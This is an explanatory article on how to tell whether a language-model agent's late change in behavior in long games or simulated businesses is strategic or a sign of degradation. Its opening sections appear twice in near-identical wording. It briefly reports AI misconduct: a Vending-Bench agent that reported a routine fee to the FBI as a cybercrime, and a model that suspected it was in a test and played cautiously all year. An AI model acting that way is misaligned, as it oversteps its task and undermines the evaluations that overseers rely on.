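# How to tell whether a language-model agent changed its behavior by strategy or by degradation

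## What counts as strategy and what counts as degradation

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to make a series of decisions. The software describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. Researchers run these agents through repeated games, simulated markets and programming jobs that last hundreds of steps, and an agent often behaves differently late in a run than it did at the start. It may be responding sensibly to the other players or the incentives, or it may have lost track of the situation, as agents running simulated businesses have done after a competent start. The record of moves can look much the same in both cases.

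Suppose that such an agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates for 120 rounds. From round 121 on it mostly defects.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5, and the cooperator it faces gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, even though both players do better if both cooperate. When the game is repeated, a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner answers a first defection by defecting forever. Steady cooperation then earns an expected total of 3/(1−δ)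 points. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. So whether the switch to defection at round 121 was sensible depends on the partner and on how much of the game remained.

The cause also determines what the run is evidence for. If cooperation fell because of something the partner did, the fall is evidence of the agent's dispositions, such as how readily it forgives. If it fell because the transcript had grown long, the same agent might have kept cooperating in a shorter run or with a tidier memory, and the measured fall is an artifact of the run's length. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) raises this kind of concern with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma that keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only the persona, the wording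 of the instructions and the format of the memory.

### One function, changing input

The model inside the agent is a function whose weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the run. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software then samples from those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. In the ordinary set-up, the model carries nothing from one round to the next except through text. The *history* is all the text the model has in front of it when it chooses an action, including past moves, messages, its own notes, and any summary the software has put in place of older material. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each history, π(action | history).

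"The policy changed at round 121" can mean loosely that the agent's moves after that point differ from its moves before, or strictly that the rule π itself changed, which does not happen with fixed weights and settings. The same function might give a 2 percent probability of defecting for the history at round 30 and an 80 percent probability for the history at round 150. Every late change is then a response to the input or a matter of chance. Saying that the agent "only reacted to its context" is true of every run, strategic or broken, so it is more useful to ask which features of the input made the difference.

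Quite small features of the context can change a model's behavior. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked models to make ten decisions in a row with prescribed probabilities, once with a record of their own earlier choices and once without. Given the same instruction to pick a named action half the time, the model Luna picked it in 94 percent of decisions without the record and 55 percent with it.

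### Dependence on consequences

A definition of strategic change should not start by assuming that the model has intentions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Observing what a system actually does is not enough to tell these cases apart, so one has to ask what it would do if the consequences were different.

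Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the reversal and goes left passes the test. The test requires this knowledge, so Kenton and colleagues separate changes made before the agent settles on its decision rule, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it cannot. Secretly rewriting the payoffs of a game would not test for strategy, because no player could respond.

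Read strictly, Kenton and colleagues' definition seems to exclude language models, but adapting it to cover their responses to changes in input seems fair to me. Under the definition, a thermostat is not an agent because it will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, although the thermostat together with its designers is. Kenton and colleagues also exclude most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because these are frozen after training. A language model's weights are frozen too, but its input can include the payoff table, the partner's moves and the number of rounds left, and it can return different actions for different payoff tables. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to inform of a change in consequences through natural language, and a model's input can describe such a change in the same way.

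## What counts as strategy and what counts as degradation

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to make a series of decisions. The software describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. Researchers run these agents through repeated games, simulated markets and programming jobs that last for hundreds of steps, and an agent often behaves differently late in a run than it did at the start. It may have good reason to change, because a different approach suits the other players or the incentives. Or it may have lost track of what it was doing, as agents running simulated businesses have done after a competent start. The record of moves can look much the same in both cases.

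Suppose that such an agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates for 120 rounds. From round 121 on it mostly defects.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner answers a first defection by defecting forever, steady cooperation earns 3/(1−δ) points on average.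 Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The change at round 121 may therefore be sensible or foolish, depending on the partner and on how much of the game remains.

The cause of a change in behavior also determines what the run is evidence for. If an agent cooperates less because of something its partner did, the drop is evidence about the agent's dispositions, such as how readily it forgives. If the drop happened because the transcript had grown long, it is an artifact of the run's length, and the same agent might have kept cooperating in a shorter run or with a tidier memory. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) raises a similar concern, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma that keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only the persona,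 the wording of the instructions and the format of the memory.

### One function, changing input

The model inside the agent is a function whose weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, stay fixed during the run. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software then samples from those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. In the ordinary set-up, only text carries over from one round to the next, so any information about earlier rounds must be in the text the model receives when it chooses. This text, called the *history*, can include past moves, messages, the model's own notes, and summaries that the software has substituted for older material. The *policy*, π(action | history), is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each history.

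"The policy changed at round 121" can therefore mean loosely that the moves after that point differ from the moves before, or strictly that π is now a different rule. The second does not happen when the weights and settings are fixed. The same function might give a 2 percent probability of defecting for the history at round 30 and 80 percent for the history at round 150. Any late change in behavior is then a response to the input or a matter of chance. Since every such run, strategic or broken, fits the description "the agent only reacted to its context", it is more useful to ask which features of the input made the difference.

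Even small changes in what a model is shown can change its behavior. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) asked models to make ten decisions in a row, choosing actions with prescribed probabilities, once with a record of their own earlier choices in view and once without. Told in both conditions to pick a named action half the time, the model Luna picked it in 94 percent of decisions without the record and in 55 percent with it.

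### Dependence on consequences

Strategic change should be defined without first assuming that the model has intentions. The main idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what the system would do if its actions had different consequences, as well as what it actually does.

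Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the reversal and now chooses left passes the test. The mouse must know about the reversal because an agent can adapt only to changes made before it settles on its decision rule. Secretly changing the payoffs of a game would therefore not show whether a player was acting strategically, since the player could not respond to the change.

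Read strictly, the definition seems to exclude language models. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, so by this account it is not an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because they are frozen after training. A language model's weights are frozen too, but its input can include the payoff table, the partner's moves and the number of rounds left, so the same weights can produce different actions for different payoff tables. Kenton and colleagues remark that natural language makes it easy to inform people of a change in consequences, and a prompt can inform a model in the same way. The test here adapts their definition by putting the change in consequences into the history and checking whether the action changes with it.

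A change in behavior is *strategic* if it depends on the expected effects of the agent's actions, given the payoffs, the other players and the time left. It is *degradation* if it comes from features of the history that are irrelevant to the payoffs, such as its length, or from losing or misreading features that are relevant.

Both definitions concern the change in behavior. Suppose that making defection unprofitable lowers the defection rate by 20 points at both round 30 and round 150. The agent clearly responds to payoffs, but the length of the transcript may still explain the whole difference in its defection rate between the two rounds.

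*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, meaning parameters of how the world works. The same causal model can contain an agent under one labelling and none under another. This objection is weaker in a repeated game, because the experimenter wrote the payoff table, set the number of rounds and can vary both. The experimenter must still make some judgements, such as whether a partner's friendly message is information about its next move or padding. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found most of them less than fully goal-directed, so dependence on consequences probably comes in degrees.

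### Eight explanations for the opening case

Retaliation is the obvious strategic explanation. If the partner defected at round 119 or 120, an agent that punishes defection would do what this one did. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and found that the models responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy. If the partner defected forty rounds before the agent did, that finding would count against retaliation.

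The agent may also have learned, without any provocation, that it can exploit its partner. If the partner has never retaliated against a stray defection, 120 rounds are plenty of time to notice. An agent that wants points then has a reason to defect and earn 5 a round instead of 3.

A known last round gives a third reason to defect. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a player who cares only about points defects there. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Models follow this reasoning unevenly. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model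 with 32 billion parameters kept contributing its usual amount in an announced last round at every temperature but one. Backward induction also requires the agent to know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid its 15-round limit from the players, so its second version withdraws an earlier comparison with backward induction.

An agent can also degrade by losing information. Length alone can reduce accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and found that accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when the visible history contained no errors. Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, can remove information entirely. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding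 agents three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their goal and progress from files on disk, but the rules existed only in the context. An early agreement between two players, or a sentence about how long the game will last, also exists only in the context and can be lost the same way. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally: if C is the compaction step, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can produce the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). A model that receives only the summary must then have identical action probabilities after both, even if its partner betrayed it in one and cooperated in the other.

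Missing facts may not explain all the damage from compressing an agent's context. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held the task and decision point fixed and sampled 24 next actions for each of several versions of the context, including the full history, a summary and only the most recent part. Keeping only the most recent part stayed competitive at moderate budgets even though it discarded most of the earlier history, but the agents could look up earlier observations again. The damage could come from omission, a distorted account of progress or poor use of what remained, and the experiments do not fully separate these causes.

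Copying is a different fault. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites earlier work in which a sentence became more likely the more often it had already appeared. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in identical states, agents imitate their own earlier responses more strongly when the context is longer. In the opening case, copying would lead the agent to follow its 120 cooperative moves with a 121st. Copying could prolong a run of defections, but something else has to start it. The type of model also matters. Wan and colleagues worked with small models, and Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their own earlier mistakes.

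An agent can reason soundly from a false premise. In a game from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), play had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was 1/0.75, or 1.33 rounds. Gemini estimated 4 rounds and sensibly concluded from that figure that cooperation was worth trying. An expected length of 4 would mean a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, well above the 50 percent threshold worked out earlier for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The true chance was 25 percent, well below that threshold. The agent in the opening case might likewise wrongly believe that the game is about to end or that its partner defected at round 120.

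Sampling noise can explain an isolated defection but is unlikely to explain a lasting shift. An agent that defects with 5 percent probability in each round, independently of other rounds, would defect ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. This calculation assumes independence, which sampled moves can violate badly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, five of the models switched actions between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time when the record of earlier choices was visible. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-move sequences contained exactly five of each action, while fair coin tosses would produce an even split about a quarter of the time.

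Last, someone may have changed the model or the software during the run. Of the eight explanations, only this one can make "the policy changed" true in the strict sense. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider verify which version is answering. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same while the model behind it changed several times. Fixing the random seed reduces variation within one version but does not guarantee that the version stays the same. Faults can have the same effect as updates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025, one of which InfoQ (2025) identifies as a context-window routing error. The effect could be large. Affonso measured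 cooperation at 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

### Mixed causes and bad strategies

These explanations can combine. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds at temperature 0.7 and told the agents that another round would very probably follow. In many settings, cooperation fell as the agents could see more of the past. They propose that one random defection provokes retaliation, the record of the retaliation stays in view for many rounds, and the model continues the pattern that now fills its context. If they are right, the defection came from chance, the retaliation from strategy and the continuation from copying, so no single label fits the whole sequence.

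Compaction can produce another mixture of strategy and degradation. Suppose a summary keeps the partner's defection at round 118 but drops the message in which the partner explained it as a mistake, and the agent then punishes the partner. The punishment may depend on consequences in the way the definition of strategic change requires, but the agent would not have punished the partner if it still had the message. The change therefore combines degradation, the loss of the message, with a strategic response to what was left.

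A strategic change can be a bad one. If an agent responds to a single defection by defecting permanently, when each round has a 99 percent chance of being followed by another and its partner is ready to cooperate again, it gives up 2 points a round over an expected 99 further rounds. This is poor play, but it is strategic if the agent would have acted differently under other payoffs or with a partner who had never defected. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in final rounds departs from backward induction, but that alone doesn't make it degradation. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but concedes that it may simply not apply backward induction. Good results don't prove that a change is strategic either. An agent that loses track of the game and starts defecting against a partner who always cooperates will raise its score from 3 points a round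 to 5, even though the change isn't strategic.

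## What the sequence of actions shows

The moves that the agent and its partner have already made are the easiest evidence to get about a change in behavior, because studying them requires no further runs. Statistics on these moves can show when the change happened and whether it could plausibly be due to luck. They can also help distinguish a change in how the agent responds from a change in the partner's moves.

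### Dating the change

A *change point* is a time at which the statistical pattern of a sequence shifts. The cumulative-sum test, a standard way to look for one, keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has happened. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection.

Suppose that an agent has been cooperating with probability 0.9 and a researcher wants to notice quickly if this falls to 0.5. The probability of a defection is 0.1 before the fall and 0.5 after it, so each defection is five times as likely if the fall has happened. The test adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the total, ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Each cooperation adds ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. If x is the amount for the current round, the new total is

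Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

so it never drops below zero. Without this floor, a long good record would hide a later change. At the old rate the sum loses 0.37 a round on average and would stand near −44 after 120 rounds. At the new rate it gains only 0.51 a round, so it would need about 86 rounds just to get back to zero.

The researcher also chooses an alarm level, here 4. Three defections in a row raise the total from 0 to 1.61, 3.22 and then 4.83, which sets off the alarm. Three defections with one cooperation among them also set it off, at 4.24. After a real fall to 0.5, the average delay is about 8 rounds (4 divided by 0.51). In the opening case the alarm would sound somewhat sooner, because the agent mostly defects from round 121 on. The last round at which the total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began.

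Three defections close together can also happen by chance. An agent that stays at 0.9 sets off this alarm about once every 325 rounds on average. If a researcher watches twenty such agents for 120 rounds each, about six will set off at least one false alarm. Raising the alarm level to 6 makes false alarms roughly seven times rarer but adds about four rounds to the detection delay.

Searching the record many times causes a similar problem. A researcher who notices a drop at round 121, splits the run there and applies an ordinary before-and-after test will get too small a p-value, because random sequences also contain splits that look like real changes. The same happens when someone tries the cooperation rate, the message length and ten other measures and reports only the one that changed. To account for this, the researcher can simulate many records of an agent whose behavior doesn't change,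 run the whole search on each one and count how often it finds something at least as striking.

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible change time and update those probabilities using the agent's moves. The resulting distribution, perhaps with most of its probability between rounds 118 and 123, shows the uncertainty that a single date would leave out. Other methods look for several changes at once by dividing the record into segments and adding a penalty for each cut. These suit an agent that breaks down and later recovers.

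All of these methods need a model of how an unchanged agent behaves. The simple version above treats the rounds as independent, but the alternating models in *Do Language Models Mix?* violated that assumption. An agent that always defected in bursts of three would repeatedly set off the alarm without having changed.

### Allowing for the partner

A test on the raw cooperation rate also raises an alarm when only the partner has changed. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If the partner's cooperation rate falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, the player's rate falls by the same amount one round later. The test raises an alarm after about 8 rounds, as before, even though the player has followed the same rule throughout.

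The remedy is to test the *reaction rule*, the probability of an action given both players' recent moves. A simple version uses only the partner's last move. Suppose the agent copies that move 95 percent of the time, and the researcher worries that it will start ignoring the partner and defecting half the time. The amounts added to the total now depend on the partner's last move.

| Partner's last move | Agent's move | Added to the total |
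|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64 |
| Cooperate | Defect | ln(0.5/0.05) = +2.30 |
| Defect | Defect | ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64 |
| Defect | Cooperate | ln(0.5/0.05) = +2.30 |

If the partner defects three times and the agent copies it each time, the total falls or stays at zero. The agent's three defections would have triggered the test on the raw rate. Two defections against a partner who has just cooperated bring the total to 4.60, which triggers the new test.

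This works only if the situations being compared also occurred early in the run. A partner who cooperates 90 percent of the time defects about 12 times in 120 rounds, which leaves about a dozen cases for estimating how the agent used to respond to defection. If the partner in the opening case never defected before round 120, there are no such cases. The agent's retaliation at round 121 might then follow a rule it had all along or a new one, and we can't tell which from the moves alone.

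Choosing how much of the past to include is harder. A grim-trigger player cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. Suppose the partner defects only in round 120. The player answers cooperation with cooperation before then, and with defection from round 122 on. If we model the player's moves as depending only on the partner's last move, its behavior appears to reverse completely, although its strategy never changed.

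Adding the player's own last move fixes this case, because a grim-trigger player that makes no mistakes cooperates if both players have just cooperated and defects otherwise. But this addition can hide a real breakdown. Suppose an agent cooperates for 120 rounds, then loses track of the game and defects from then on. The rule "repeat your own last move" fits the whole run except the first defection, so a researcher who accepts the rule will miss the breakdown.

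A reaction rule that covers more past rounds takes more data to estimate. Two players' moves over the last two rounds make 16 possible situations, and over three rounds 64, which leaves fewer than two observations per situation, on average, in a run of 120 rounds. If the agent's weights are fixed, a model of the agent that included the complete history would show no change in how it reacts. A change in the estimated reaction rule therefore means that the rule the researcher chose left out something that matters, which might be an old betrayal, the approaching last round or the length of the transcript.

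A stable reaction rule does not show that the agent is playing strategically. If the transcript always lists the partner's move last, a model that just repeats the most recent action word in its context will produce perfect tit-for-tat.

### Switching between actions

The order of an agent's moves can rule out some explanations even when its cooperation rate is steady. An agent that cooperates in half of all rounds might be choosing at random, alternating strictly or playing in long streaks. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured these patterns in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* with the switching rate S, the share of rounds in which an agent's action differs from its previous one.

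Lorè and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters through the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games. They described each game in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project, and ran it both with and without a short message from each player before every round. In every combination, 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds, for a total of 19,200 pairings. The agents weren't told how many rounds they would play. Averaged over all combinations, agents switched 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them.

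The first figure is higher than independent random choice can produce. Let p be the probability of one of the two actions, A, and let r be the correlation between an agent's consecutive choices. If both stay constant, the probability of choosing A twice in a row is p² + r·p(1−p). A switch happens when exactly one of the two choices is A, so its probability is twice the difference between p and that quantity:

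S = 2p(1−p)(1−r)

If choices are independent, r is zero and S is 2p(1−p), which reaches its maximum of one half at p = 0.5. So if S is above one half, r must be negative whatever p is, and the agent tends to avoid its previous action. If S is below one half, the sign of r also depends on p. For example, when S is 0.3, r is +0.4 if p is 0.5 but about −0.18 if p is 0.85.

Two of the models were far from the boundary. Without messages, the Qwen model switched 94.4 percent of the time, and it switched at every opportunity in 91.5 percent of its ten-round sequences. A fair coin would do that in one of every 512 sequences on average.

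Alternation could still be a response to the partner, but mutual tit-for-tat can't explain pairs that alternate in step, moving together from A to B and back to A. Two tit-for-tat players who start with different actions swap them every round, so each one alternates, but never with both playing the same action. If they start with the same action, they repeat it forever. Many of the model pairs alternated in step. In Snowdrift, a game in which the best reply to either action is the other one, both Qwen agents alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 pairings, and in 88.2 percent of those they moved in step.

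Self-interest can't explain the alternation in Harmony, a game in which A earns more than B whatever the partner does. Two players who always choose A get 5 points each per round, while two who alternate in step between A and B average 2.5. Yet both Qwen agents alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 pairings. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action word would fit the pattern, but testing this would require presenting the earlier rounds differently. The games were also too short to reveal late decline, and the alternation began almost at once. A sequence of actions can therefore rule out particular explanations, though this result concerns small models that don't reason at length before acting.

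A high switching rate is easier to interpret when there is a human comparison. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. Human players changed their numbers less often as the group closed in, and in groups of ten or more, 19 percent kept one number for a whole game when they could see the size of the error. No model player did this in any condition. When the group learned that its total was 10 too high, human groups lowered it by about 7.7 on average, while model groups lowered it by about 13.9 and overshot the target. The models responded to the feedback, mostly in the right direction, but their constant switching slowed the group down. Heavy switching can therefore come from reacting poorly to relevant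 information as well as from ignoring it.

### Drift and uncertainty

Someone who knows the agent's action probabilities, as well as its moves, can take the analysis further. Suppose that the probability of cooperating is p in one round and q in the next, and that the two choices are otherwise independent. The agent switches if it cooperates and then defects, or the reverse, so the expected switching rate is

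E = p(1−q) + (1−p)q = p + q − 2pq

Now subtract the squared change in probability, (q−p)² = p² + q² − 2pq. What remains is p − p² + q − q², so

E = (q−p)² + p(1−p) + q(1−q)

Lorè and colleagues call the first term probability drift, which measures how far the agent's inclination has moved between the rounds. They call the other two terms together action uncertainty, which measures how undecided the agent was within each round.

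If an agent's probability of cooperating moves from 0.95 in one round to 0.55 in the next, its expected switching rate is 0.455. Drift contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and uncertainty contributes 0.0475 + 0.2475 = 0.295. An agent whose probability stays at 0.65 in both rounds has the same expected switching rate, but all of it comes from uncertainty.

Splitting expected switching into drift and uncertainty requires the model's action probabilities. With a closed model, a researcher can estimate them by sampling the same decision many times. Lorè and colleagues read them from the models' outputs, holding each earlier history fixed and changing only the latest message. For Qwen, seeing the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.94 points compared with no message, 4.22 from less drift and 8.72 from less uncertainty. Irrelevant sentences about the color of the sky and the number of sides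 of a square lowered it by 7.39 points, nearly all from less uncertainty. The drop with irrelevant text was more than half as large as the drop with the real message, though the real message did more to keep the model's inclination steady.

In another experiment, removing one component of Qwen's internal activity raised switching from 6 to 70 percent, though the model stayed nearly certain about each choice. A researcher who saw only the frequent switching might have mistaken it for indecision.

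Drift and rising uncertainty can each occur with or without degradation, so neither measures it. An agent's behavior should drift after a partner betrays it, but it might also drift because the transcript has grown too long. Uncertainty could rise because the agent is confused or because its options have become nearly equal.

### Giving the strategy a name

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise well-known strategies and apply it to the agent's moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They simulated games by players following these strategies, some with 5 percent random errors, and trained several classifiers to tell the strategies apart. The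 best was a recurrent neural network, which reads the rounds in order and carries information forward. It identified the strategy correctly for about 94 percent of the players when the games contained errors.

They then applied it to ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between language models and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9. By this count, GPT-4o's most common strategy was win-stay-lose-shift, at 34.1 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was unconditional cooperation, at 31.7 percent.

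The classifier's 94 percent accuracy applies to players who follow one of the four strategies. A language model may follow none of them, but the classifier must still divide its probability among the four. An agent that has lost track of the game and repeats one action will probably get a confident label of "always cooperate" or "always defect". The 0.9 threshold removes games with ambiguous classifications, but it can't catch this kind of mistake.

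Ten rounds can also be too few to identify a strategy. Against a partner who never defects, three of the four strategies produce ten cooperations in a row, so no classifier could tell them apart. Huynh and colleagues handle this by adding rules that assign every compatible label. They also warn that their games may be too short, citing research on human players in which runs of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture learning. Their account of Llama 3.1 405B also calls for some caution, because they report win-stay-lose-shift as its most common strategy in the results, at 46.5 percent, but write in the conclusion that it frequently defaults to always defecting.

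If a researcher looks for a change late in a run by classifying successive stretches of a long game, the label can change even when the agent's strategy hasn't. For example, an agent that plays tit-for-tat throughout may be labeled "always cooperate" in the first half and "tit-for-tat" in the second if its partner starts defecting halfway through, because the two strategies produce the same actions until the partner defects.

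### Long runs of a simulated business

A simulated business has no short list of strategies to test against, so researchers often look for the point when useful activity stops. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

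Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether the growing context caused the decline. In most of their experiments, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of the run. The input stopped growing once that window was full, so if its growth explained the decline, sales should have stopped before then. The mean number of days for each model was as follows.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
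|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input can't be the whole explanation. The conclusion seems right, but the correlation is weak support for it, because excluding one of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. Even the higher correlation needn't mean that full windows cause failures, since a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will get through more days before either event. The individual gaps are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input stopped growing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before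 its input stopped growing.

The comparison also doesn't rule out loss of information as a cause. Once the context window is full, each new message displaces an old one, so an agent could lose a supplier's address or an outstanding order on day 60 or day 100. The agents had tools for storing notes, but Sonnet never retrieved the long daily summaries it wrote.

The transcripts show more about the cause. An agent would read an expected delivery date in an email and assume that the goods had arrived that morning, although they might come later in the day. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error. In one run, Sonnet then decided to close the business and, when the daily fee continued, reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. That run lasted only about 18 simulated days, so the trouble seems to have started with a misreading rather than a very long history. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent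 declared its business a failure by message 245 and began to recover some 800 messages later, after it noticed the date on an email. A test that assumes a single change would describe that run badly, because the agent's behavior changed twice.

An average over several runs can show a decline that did not occur in the individual runs. Average tool use by Sonnet and o3-mini fell over time, but Backlund and Petersson attribute this largely to fewer runs still being in progress. A researcher should therefore find the change point in each run before averaging.

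Those models date from early 2025. The successor test lasts a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes added complications such as dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, keeps a leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2*, on which GPT-6 Astra ranks first with an average of $15,514.70 from a starting balance of $500. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5. Leading models no longer normally collapse within the first few months.

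An agent can end with a low balance without having deteriorated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the test makers' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model suspected all year that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. If that account is accurate, the poor result came from steady caution, with no sign of a change partway through.

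### An index of drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measurements into one score. They include the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the order in which an agent uses its tools, agreement between agents, and how often people have to step in. Each component runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect stability, and the index is their weighted average over a window of the last 50 interactions. A score below 0.75 in three windows in a row counts as drift.

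Rath modelled the behavior of systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in 847 simulated workflows. Task success was 87.3 percent for stable systems and 50.6 percent for drifted ones, and people had to intervene about three times as often in the drifted systems. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of deployed agents, although later parts of the paper refer to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months.

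The link between drift and human intervention is also partly circular. Rath calls a system drifted when its index is low, and the index includes the rate of human intervention, so drifted systems will tend to need more intervention by definition.

Even with real data, the index would count every departure from the first 20 interactions as a loss of stability. An agent that sensibly changed its tools because its task had changed would score worse than one that kept using the same tools. An operator could use the index to choose which runs to look at, but would need other evidence to distinguish strategy from degradation.

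### Goals and errors

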